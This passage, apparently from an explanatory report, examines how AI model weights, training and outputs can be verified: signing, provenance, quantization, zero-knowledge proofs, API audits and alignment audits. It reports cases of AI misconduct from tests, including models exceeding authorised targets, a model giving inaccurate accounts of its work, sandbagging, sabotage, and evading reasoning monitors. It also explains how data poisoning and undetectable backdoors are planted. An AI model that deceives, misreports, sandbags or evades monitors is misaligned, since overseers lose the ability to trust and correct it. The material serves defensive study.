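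The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for this in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher computes the digest of each file. It can process many files at once and divide very large files into portions.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a **manifest**. It can also compute one digest for the whole list, called a root hash, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value.
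3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. A user checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the digests of the files on her disk, and compares them with the manifest.

A user who needs only some of the files can check just those. Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key or with Sigstore, a free service that records signatures in a public log. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate to a publisher who has logged in, so the publisher has no long-term key for an attacker to steal.

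Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs a model automatically when its author uploads it.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature can reveal tampering on the way to the customer but not between training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter the weights while they wait for release. Even a signature made at the end of training depends on the system that made it. In its announcement of the first stable version of the signing software, Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

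### Checking the weights before they run

A signature protects the shop only if something checks it before the model starts. KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, often downloads the weights after Kubernetes has admitted the program, so a tool that checks container images at admission does not check those weights. Someone who broke into the storage server could replace them, and the refund assistant would start normally.

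*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes that KServe's own download program should check the digest or signature and block the model from starting if the check fails. Kliukovkin measured the added time with a 140 GB file, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) stored at 16 bits each. The download took about 37 minutes. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while computing it afterwards brought the total to about 57 minutes because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again.

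These figures come from tests on one machine with a fairly slow disk, using files of mostly random data. But the result probably applies more widely, since a processor can usually compute a digest faster than a network or disk can deliver the data. The obstacle is adoption. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin wrote, and operators who wanted to check signatures on downloaded models had to set up the checks themselves.

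As in the MySQL example, a valid signature is not enough. An attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older signed version with a known flaw, so Kliukovkin wants the rule to name the expected model and, where possible, its version.

### What the digest leaves out

A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight occupies:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Changing any one of those bytes changes the digest, but the effect on the model's behaviour depends on which bits change. BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent (which sets its scale) and seven for its remaining digits. If a weight is about 0.01, flipping its last bit changes it by less than 1%, which would rarely matter. Flipping the first bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 3 × 10³⁶, which could ruin the model's output. The two altered files have different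 digests, but comparing the digests can't show which change was harmless.

A model file's bytes can also change while its weights stay the same. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a way to compress models to about 70% of their size so that every weight can still be recovered exactly. It would reduce the 140 GB file to about 98 GB. The compressed file would have a new digest, so a rule that listed only the original digest would reject it.

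Adding a comment to a program's source code can also change a digest without changing what the program does. But an engineer can read the difference between two versions of the source code, while she would learn very little from a list of changed weights. She has to run two models to find out whether they behave alike.

### The copy that people actually run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a **quantized** copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the 140 GB model shrinks to about 35 GB, plus some extra data for scaling the weights. The copy often comes from someone outside the company that trained the model, and that company's signature does not cover it.

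The converter could sign the new file, but the signature would show only who made it. To check that the copy came from the original weights, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often publishers provide enough information for this. They studied the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained model files, none fully recorded the software build used for the conversion, and only 19 named the release of the conversion program. By comparison, Debian's tests can reproduce more than 96% of its packages bit for bit.

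The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these collections, all by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model's page, they could reproduce one. They reproduced seven after supplying two missing details:

- **The format of each part of the model.** The page gave one label for the whole file, but the publisher had stored some parts at higher precision.
- **A compiler setting for multiplication and addition.** Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results occasionally differ enough to change the stored weights.

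The differences had almost no measurable effect on quality. In one test, Liu and Tsai converted the same model with each setting and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The two files scored 10.750 and 10.744, but a digest check would identify them as different models.

If a verifier accepts small differences, an attacker can hide changes among them. A statistical check that allowed for legitimate variation could miss random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or about 3 million weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the researchers used. The check also missed a targeted change to the part of the model that represents individual words. Liu and Tsai conclude that publishers should record the conversion fully so that a verifier can require an exact match.

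Some conversions also use a file of statistics showing which weights matter most. The researchers recalculated this file from the same text and the same model, but got slightly different numbers. Their version changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the converted model, so a verifier needs the publisher's own file.

### Comparing training with a build

Quantizing a model is a modest calculation on one computer, and it is already difficult to reproduce. Training is far larger. Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA, the public framework based on BAB, to machine learning, with provenance that records how a developer trained a model. The comparison with a software build is useful, but it breaks down in several places:

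| | Building the address-book binary | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Source code, libraries, compiler and build command | Training code, data, any starting weights, random seeds, software libraries and hardware |
| Time | Minutes or hours | Often weeks or months on many processors |
| Repeating it to check the result | Cheap, and often exact if the build is designed for it | Very expensive, and usually not exact |
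| Reading the inputs | A reviewer can read each change to the code | Nobody can read all the data |

The seeds are the starting values for the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. A developer can record and reuse them. The hardware causes more trouble, because computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they do them.

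Two training runs on the same data can end with different digests even if nobody tampers with either, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they divide long sums among many parts of a chip, and a different chip may add the numbers in a different order. During training, each small difference alters the weights, and the altered weights feed into the next step.

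Google had begun to extend its controls to models by the time it published *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*. The white paper describes signed provenance that links a model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider could not replace the weights unnoticed. But Google found it particularly hard to reach the higher SLSA build levels with models, because training takes a long time, uses a lot of computing power and is difficult to isolate from other systems.

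It considered three ways to record which data a training job used:

- **Log the data as the program loads it.** This misses any data that the program loads some other way.
- **Search the storage system's records.** These cover every file that a job opens, but it is often hard to work out which model or dataset a file belonged to.
- **Run the job in a sandbox.** The engineers list the inputs in advance, and the sandbox blocks everything else. This is closest to the hermetic builds in Google's software process, but every team would have to use it.

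Google was still deciding how a model's record should identify its training data. The record could give the dataset's address, but someone might change the contents later. It could instead include a cryptographic summary of every example, which would let an auditor test whether a particular document was in the training data.

A long training run also saves many intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints, so it can resume after a breakdown. An attacker could alter a checkpoint and wait for the next restart. Signing every checkpoint would expose the change, but Google's signing software left this off by default because signing adds a delay.

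### Proving how a model was trained

A signed training record is a statement by the developer. CoSAI compares three kinds of claim: that a model has a particular digest, that it came from a particular process and inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. In each case, the signature shows who made the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, customers can stop trusting the signer, but they could not have detected the problem from the signature.

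The simplest way to get stronger evidence is to have an auditor repeat the training, which works only if both runs give the same result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses the rounding problem that can make them differ. The auditor would still need the data and enough computing power to repeat whatever she wanted to check.

Other proposals use **zero-knowledge proofs**. With such a proof, a developer can convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without showing her the private data involved. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, so it can't switch to other weights later. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover different amounts of the training process:

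| Type of proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of each training step | The developer correctly updated the committed weights using the committed data | Whether the data was suitable |
| Proof of a privacy method | The developer limited the influence of each example and added the promised random noise | Whether the rest of the training was correct |
| Proof of a result | The finished model reaches a certain score on inputs that the auditor chose | How the developer produced the model |

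Proving every training step takes too much computation for large language models, so researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with less training. The developer can leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small added part, called an adapter, which leaves much less to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes linking such proofs to records of where the data came from and rules about its use. A shop that adapted a model to its refund policy could then show that it had used only approved examples.

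Proving a result takes less computation because the amount does not depend on how long the training took. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *zkLLMPoT* on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Producing the proof took 131 seconds for the largest model and 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. An auditor could check a proof in under half a second. These times cover only the operations the researchers benchmarked, with inputs of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). A refund assistant might have to read thousands of tokens.

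A good score would also be weak evidence that a model has no back door. Someone could train the refund assistant to approve every request that contained a certain phrase. Unless the auditor's test happened to include that phrase, the model could earn the same score as one without the back door, and the proof would still be valid.

### How far training records have spread

Developers have adopted signatures faster than training records. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) listed training data sources and hardware among the information they hoped to add to the new format later. In NVIDIA's signed bundles, training details are optional.

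In October 2026, two Dell engineers wrote in the summary of a conference talk that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks", including SLSA (Sun and Evans, 2026). Their system combines existing tools to record each stage of a model's development, check the machines involved, and stop a model from advancing if its records are missing or out of order. A company could use this system internally today, but its customers would still have to trust the company's records.

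In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes a common standard for signing the training data, the weights, the running model and each output. The draft is an individual's proposal and has no official standing.

Where records are missing, investigators can look for similarities between models. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) compares NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen models, since NVIDIA states in its documentation that some Nemotron models started from Qwen weights. One method compares the weights and another compares the models' behaviour. These comparisons may reveal a relationship that the publisher never mentioned, but they can't replace a record of the data and code used in training.

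### When the customer sees only a name

The shop may never have a copy of the weights. Many businesses send their text to a provider's computers and get back an answer labelled with a model's name. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller or quantized model, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. Even if the motive is innocent, a shop that tested its refund assistant on one model would be relying on another.

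The customer has no file to hash, so she has to judge the model by its answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a different answer doesn't prove that the model is different. In 2024, Gao and colleagues approached this with a statistical test. The customer collects many answers from the service and many from a copy of the model that she trusts, then tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

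*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) extends the idea to providers that try to avoid detection. An auditor sends the service one prompt and runs the same prompt 99 times on her own copy of the model. She gives all 100 answers a numerical score and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. She repeats this with many prompts. If the service's answers repeatedly rank near the bottom, it is probably running a different model.

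A dishonest provider could use the cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, and the ranks would still look nearly normal. It could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the right model. The auditor therefore needs prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and enough of them to detect a small difference.

A more basic limitation of these tests is that the auditor needs a copy of the model to compare with. She can get one if the developer has published the weights. If only the developer has them, customers can detect a change by comparing today's answers with last month's, but they cannot tell whether last month's model was the right one.

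The tests also compare complete services. If the provider added hidden instructions to every request, the answers might change even though the weights had not.

### Repeating a single answer

A statistical test can show that a service is suspicious overall, but the shop may want to know which model approved a particular 5,000-dollar refund. An auditor with the weights, the full input and the random seed could rerun the request and check whether she got the same answer.

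Rounding is a problem here too. A provider's computer processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. If "approve" and "escalate" are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which word comes first, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

Programmers can write the calculations so that their order stays the same however many requests arrive. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an auditor with the same model, software and type of processor can then check an answer simply by running the request once and looking for an exact match. But many providers use different processors and their own software, so even an honest provider's answers will sometimes differ from the auditor's, and she needs a statistical test that allows for this.

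*LLM-42* (2026) describes another way to get repeatable answers. The computer first generates some words quickly, without controlling the order of its additions. It then recalculates them in a fixed order before showing them to the user. If the two versions disagree, it discards the words from that point and continues from the fixed version. The provider keeps most of its normal speed. A customer can use this to check the provider only if she, or an auditor she trusts, can run the same model.

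Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that requirement. A provider can prove that an answer came from the weights it committed to, without revealing them. Early systems, such as zkLLM and zkGPT, proved the calculation for one step of the model at a time, and newer ones can prove a whole answer at once, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The customer would still need a reason to believe the committed weights were the model she wanted, which the developer could provide by signing the commitment along with the model's manifest.

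### Services with hardware attestation

Remote attestation avoids the problem of repeating the calculation. Google's Private AI Compute uses it, and so does Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI models on data from people's devices. Apple publishes digests of its server software in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software from the log.

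Both companies designed these services to keep personal data private, and the software is the natural thing to check for that purpose. A digest of the software is not necessarily evidence of the weights. Suppose a server's program reads its weights from a separate disk. There are three possibilities:

- **The chip measures the weights as well as the program.** Changing the weights changes the report.
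- **The program contains the expected digest of the weights and refuses any others.** The report covers the weights indirectly, because nobody can change the expected digest without changing the program.
- **The program loads whatever weights it finds.** The report would be the same for any model.

In June 2024, Apple publicly promised to publish measurements of the code that runs on its servers. Google's processor reports, as NCC Group's consultants described them, include a digest of the server's software. Neither fact by itself establishes whether the measurements cover the model's weights. A user of either service who wanted to know which model had answered would need to confirm that they do, rather than infer it from the word "attested".

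A shop could set up the stronger arrangement for itself by running an open model in a trusted execution environment, with a program that checks the weights against a signed manifest. The payment service could then require a hardware report for that program, as a hospital can with Confidential Space, to verify which weights produced the refund request.

### Who can verify each part

| Part of the chain | Who can check it now | What they need |
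|---|---|---|
| From data to weights | Mainly the developer | Complete records of the training run. Outsiders must usually rely on the developer's word |
| From the developer to a downloaded copy | Anyone with the files | A signed manifest, which many publishers do not provide |
| From the original to a quantized copy | Anyone who can repeat the conversion | The original weights and details of the conversion that publishers rarely record in full |
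| From the disk to the running model | The operator of the server | A digest check when the model loads. A customer also needs attestation that covers the weights |
| From the running model to an answer | Someone with the same weights | The full input, the seed and a matching set-up, or many answers for a statistical test |

A company that downloads a signed open model and runs it on its own servers can therefore check every step after the model's publication. If it rents a model whose weights only the provider holds, it usually can't check any of these steps and has to trust the provider about which model produced an answer.

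## What could take the place of code review for weights?

When Ben's colleague reviewed the birthday feature, she had perhaps forty changed lines to read, and she could say what each one did. She missed the leap-day mistake, but it was visible in those lines. Suppose the shop fine-tunes every weight of the 70-billion-parameter model behind its refund assistant, using last year's customer emails. The change is then a list of up to 70 billion new numbers. A reviewer who read one per second would need about 2,200 years, and she still wouldn't know whether the assistant now pays refunds it used to refuse, because its behaviour depends on all the weights together. Training a small adapter instead would shorten the list without making it easier to understand.

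A digest can identify the new weights, but someone still has to decide whether to approve them. The developer can test the model's behaviour, search it for hidden aims, examine its inner workings, bring in outside evaluators, or review the data and code that went into training. Only the last resembles code review, and Google's BAB already makes an exception for fast-changing machine learning code.

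### Testing behaviour before release

A behavioural evaluation puts a model in many prepared situations and scores what it does. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. A shop could run a similar test by giving its refund assistant an order that the payment tool rejects and checking whether the assistant tries to pay the customer some other way.

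A model can get a perfect score on one test and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in that simulation, but the number was still far from zero.

Later that September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of its test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it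 did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not publicly identify at the time.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the decision. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard, but a model that keeps trying may also continue when it should stop and ask. A refund assistant with the same fault might get around the manager's approval and then tell the customer that the manager had agreed.

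OpenAI's decision resembles BAB blocking a job, because OpenAI stopped a product it wanted to launch on the basis of evidence about the model. But BAB applies a rule written in advance, and Borg enforces it against the person who wants to run the program. OpenAI itself chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as passing. The press reports don't give the scores or the threshold.

OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report for the launch, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1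 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standards.

### Searching for hidden aims

An evaluation finds only the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to test. An **alignment audit** is a more open-ended search for aims or habits that the developer did not intend and that the model may conceal. Researchers test how well audits work through **auditing games**, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it.

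*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers would not want, then trained it to hide this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so researchers have since built AI agents to do the searching. One agent, which Anthropic also used to assess its Claude 4 models, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

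AuditBench is a larger and harder test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to disclose it.

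An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The models hardest to investigate had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Average success on those was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

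These detection rates limit what the shop can learn from a clean audit. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that the audited model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%. The agent in AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so an agent using a more capable model might detect more.

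*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a planted secret loyalty to a particular party. Auditors using five standard techniques for questioning a model detected none of these loyalties, even when they knew what activated them. Detection rose modestly when the auditors instead knew whom the model served, but a real auditor would be unlikely to know that in advance.

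Anthropic has also tested a light version of the audit it uses before releasing its own models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five correctly.

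The agent's report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This is encouraging for audits that include a person, but the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

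Auditors did much worse against models designed to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. This could make a dangerous model look harmless. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. Two of the five models in the main game were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had missed one of them and wrongly flagged all three of the other models, so they had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

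Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out its full ability. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for proving that a model was doing it.

Audits are easier when a model writes down its reasons. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors who could only question a model were much more successful when the model often mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). This evidence may become less reliable. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that, in some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

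In all these games, researchers planted the behaviours with narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results depend on how the behaviours were planted and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Nobody knows the detection rate for unintended hidden aims.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could work out what a model will do from its weights, they would have something close to code review, and an analytic basis for trusting the model. Interpretability research works toward this by studying a model's internal activity as it processes text. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into features that people can often give a label, such as "government regulation".

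In AuditBench, this tool helped the agent investigate a model that had learned to criticise AI regulation. With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. When the tool showed it features related to regulation, the agent asked more about it and succeeded in 8. But two tools that only gave the model text to continue succeeded in 15.

The broader results were similar. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for examining a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. The agent sometimes had relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing answers to fit the tests. The tool displayed features related to the format of such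 problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Taylor and colleagues trained simpler detectors, called probes, to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. A probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. It also flagged benign models that the opposing team had taught odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

For now, these tools can help an auditor decide where to look. Ben's colleague can read his change and confirm that it never sends data outside the company, but an auditor can't use any current interpretability tool to confirm that a large model will never approve a fraudulent refund.

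### Asking an outsider

An outside evaluator could serve as the second person that code review requires. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried this by running their in-house evaluations on each other's models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The models were already public, so the exercise could not have blocked their release.

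OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. A second set of tests is useful because its results can differ from the developer's. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their authorised target.

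Both results can be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. But a customer who saw only one result would have wrongly concluded either that Astra always stays within its limits or that it always exceeds them more than Sol does.

An outside evaluator usually has less power than a second engineer reviewing code, who can block a change by withholding approval. If the evaluator can only publish its findings, it can embarrass the developer, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

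### Reviewing what went into training

The developer could review the inputs to training instead of the result. Training code is ordinary software, so two engineers can review it like any other code. People can also read the data for a small fine-tuning job. In AuditBench, each model that learned from conversations trained on 6,000 of them, and half of these demonstrated the hidden behaviour. A colleague who opened these files of conversations would probably notice most of the behaviours quickly, although the auditing agent usually missed them in the finished models. The shop could ask two employees to read the emails and replies it uses to fine-tune its refund assistant.

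Reading the training data does not always show what a model will learn from it. Treutlein and colleagues removed instructions to sabotage and reasoning about sabotage from the examples they used to train their saboteurs. When they asked one model to continue a sentence about its next deployment, it still wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic. They suggest that it may have learned the aim indirectly from another model's answers.

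The text used to train a large model from scratch is too long for anyone to read, and a very small part of it can plant a back door. To measure how small that part can be, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to try to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

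Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered instead. A hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text:

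250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion

If the other documents were about the same length, roughly one in 620,000 would be poisoned. A reviewer reading a thousand random documents a day would take well over a year, on average, to come across one.

Automatic filters could search much faster and might easily catch gibberish, but a back door that made a refund assistant approve certain requests could use more natural text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a back door. They did not train any models with more than 13 billion parameters from scratch, so the figure of 250 may not hold for the largest models.

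### Back doors that no test can find

Better tests may not be able to find every back door. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank tests the model and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

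In their notation, honest training produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces another classifier, h̃, together with a key. Given an input x, the holder of the key can find a very similar input x′ that reverses the answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The back door is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such back doors are possible in two settings, each with its own assumptions.

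If the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers, the company can hide a back door in any classifier. The altered classifier behaves differently from the original only when an input contains a valid digital signature. To find such an input by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This guarantee of secrecy does not apply if the bank can inspect the weights.

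For certain simple training methods, the back door stays hidden even if the bank has the weights and all the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but chooses the starting numbers itself instead of drawing them at random. The proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. It covers random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, both far simpler than a language model. Their paper leaves open whether the same can be done to a large language model in this setting.

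The second result is a problem for relying on training records, because a record could truthfully list the code, the data and even the starting numbers, and the back door would still be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the customer supply the random numbers, or having several servers generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest. The developer would also have to prove that it had used those numbers, which would take a lot of computation.

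An attacker who can only poison the data has less room to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. His argument has three steps:

1. The attacker supplies examples of inputs that should trigger the back door and inputs that should not.
2. Training on them produces a model that can tell the two apart, so the training process has learned the attacker's rule.
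3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule about equally well.

If the secret rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

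The defender needs examples of the trigger, so this method can't reveal whether a model has a back door. It would help most after an incident. If the shop found a series of fraudulent refunds, it might use the emails that led to them to work out which other emails would have the same effect.

Together, the two papers give a reason to control the training process even though nobody can read the resulting weights. Known cryptographically protected back doors require an attacker to choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. If the developer can prevent both, an attacker has to plant the back door through the training data, which makes its trigger harder to keep secret once defenders have seen it in use.

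### Is passing a test enough?

Companies already rely on much software that none of their employees have read, such as databases and compilers. They trust it because it passes tests, has worked for years and can do only limited damage. Code review also misses flaws, as the experiments with reviewers showed. On this view, a tested model with tightly limited permissions is no worse than much of the software companies run today.

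Suppose, for example, that the refund assistant can refund at most 50 dollars at a time and makes no wrong refunds in 1,000 tests. If those tests are a fair sample of real requests, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. With 400 requests a day, that would mean at most about 1.2 wrong refunds, or 60 dollars, on an average day, which is less than many shops lose to human error.

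The assumption that the tests are a fair sample is weak. A thousand ordinary emails would almost certainly not include the phrase that activates a back door. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's system card reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If the refund assistant behaved well only when it noticed a test, ten thousand more tests of the same kind would make the shop more confident in an incorrect estimate.

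Code review avoids this problem. An engineer could write a program that behaves differently during tests, but the program would have to contain instructions for doing so, which a reviewer could find. The program also can't change its instructions in response to being reviewed.

How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the payment system also caps the assistant's refunds at 2,000 dollars a day, the shop can't lose more than that in a day through refunds, even if every test result was misleading. Passing the tests is then a reasonable basis for letting the assistant handle refunds, but a poor one for letting it change the shop's bank details, because one rare failure could be very costly and the tests may not have included it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI supplemented its own tests with monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools.

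### What a signed result could record

An evaluator could sign its results much as Google's build system signs provenance. The record would have to identify exactly what the evaluator tested and how:

| Field | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | The root hash of the model's signed manifest |
| Set-up | The digest of the system prompt, the tools available and the safeguards switched on |
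| Tests | "Refund limits, version 3", with the digest of the test file |
| Result | No unauthorised refunds in 1,000 runs |
| Evaluator's access | Conversation only, or the weights as well |
| Date | 20 November 2026 |
| Evaluator | The testing company's name and signature |

The digest of the test file identifies which version the evaluator used while keeping the questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass them. The version and date are necessary because tests change. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's published health scores after finding that it had set up the evaluation wrongly. It also updated several alignment tests and added new results for the same model. A customer who relied on a signed copy of the old health scores would need a way to learn that OpenAI had replaced them, such as an expiry date or a list of withdrawn results.

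A valid signature would not mean that the evaluator had chosen good tests or run them properly. A customer's rule would have to name the evaluators and tests it accepts, just as the MySQL policy accepted only one source repository. A developer could also hire five evaluators and show customers only the most flattering result. To prevent this, evaluators could agree to enter every result in a public log before sending it to the developer.

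The result would not cover any later version of the weights. This is sensible after fine-tuning, since even a small amount of training can plant a hidden behaviour. But a shop that fine-tunes its refund assistant every week would need a new evaluation each time.

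## Can the text that steers an agent be reviewed and fixed in advance?

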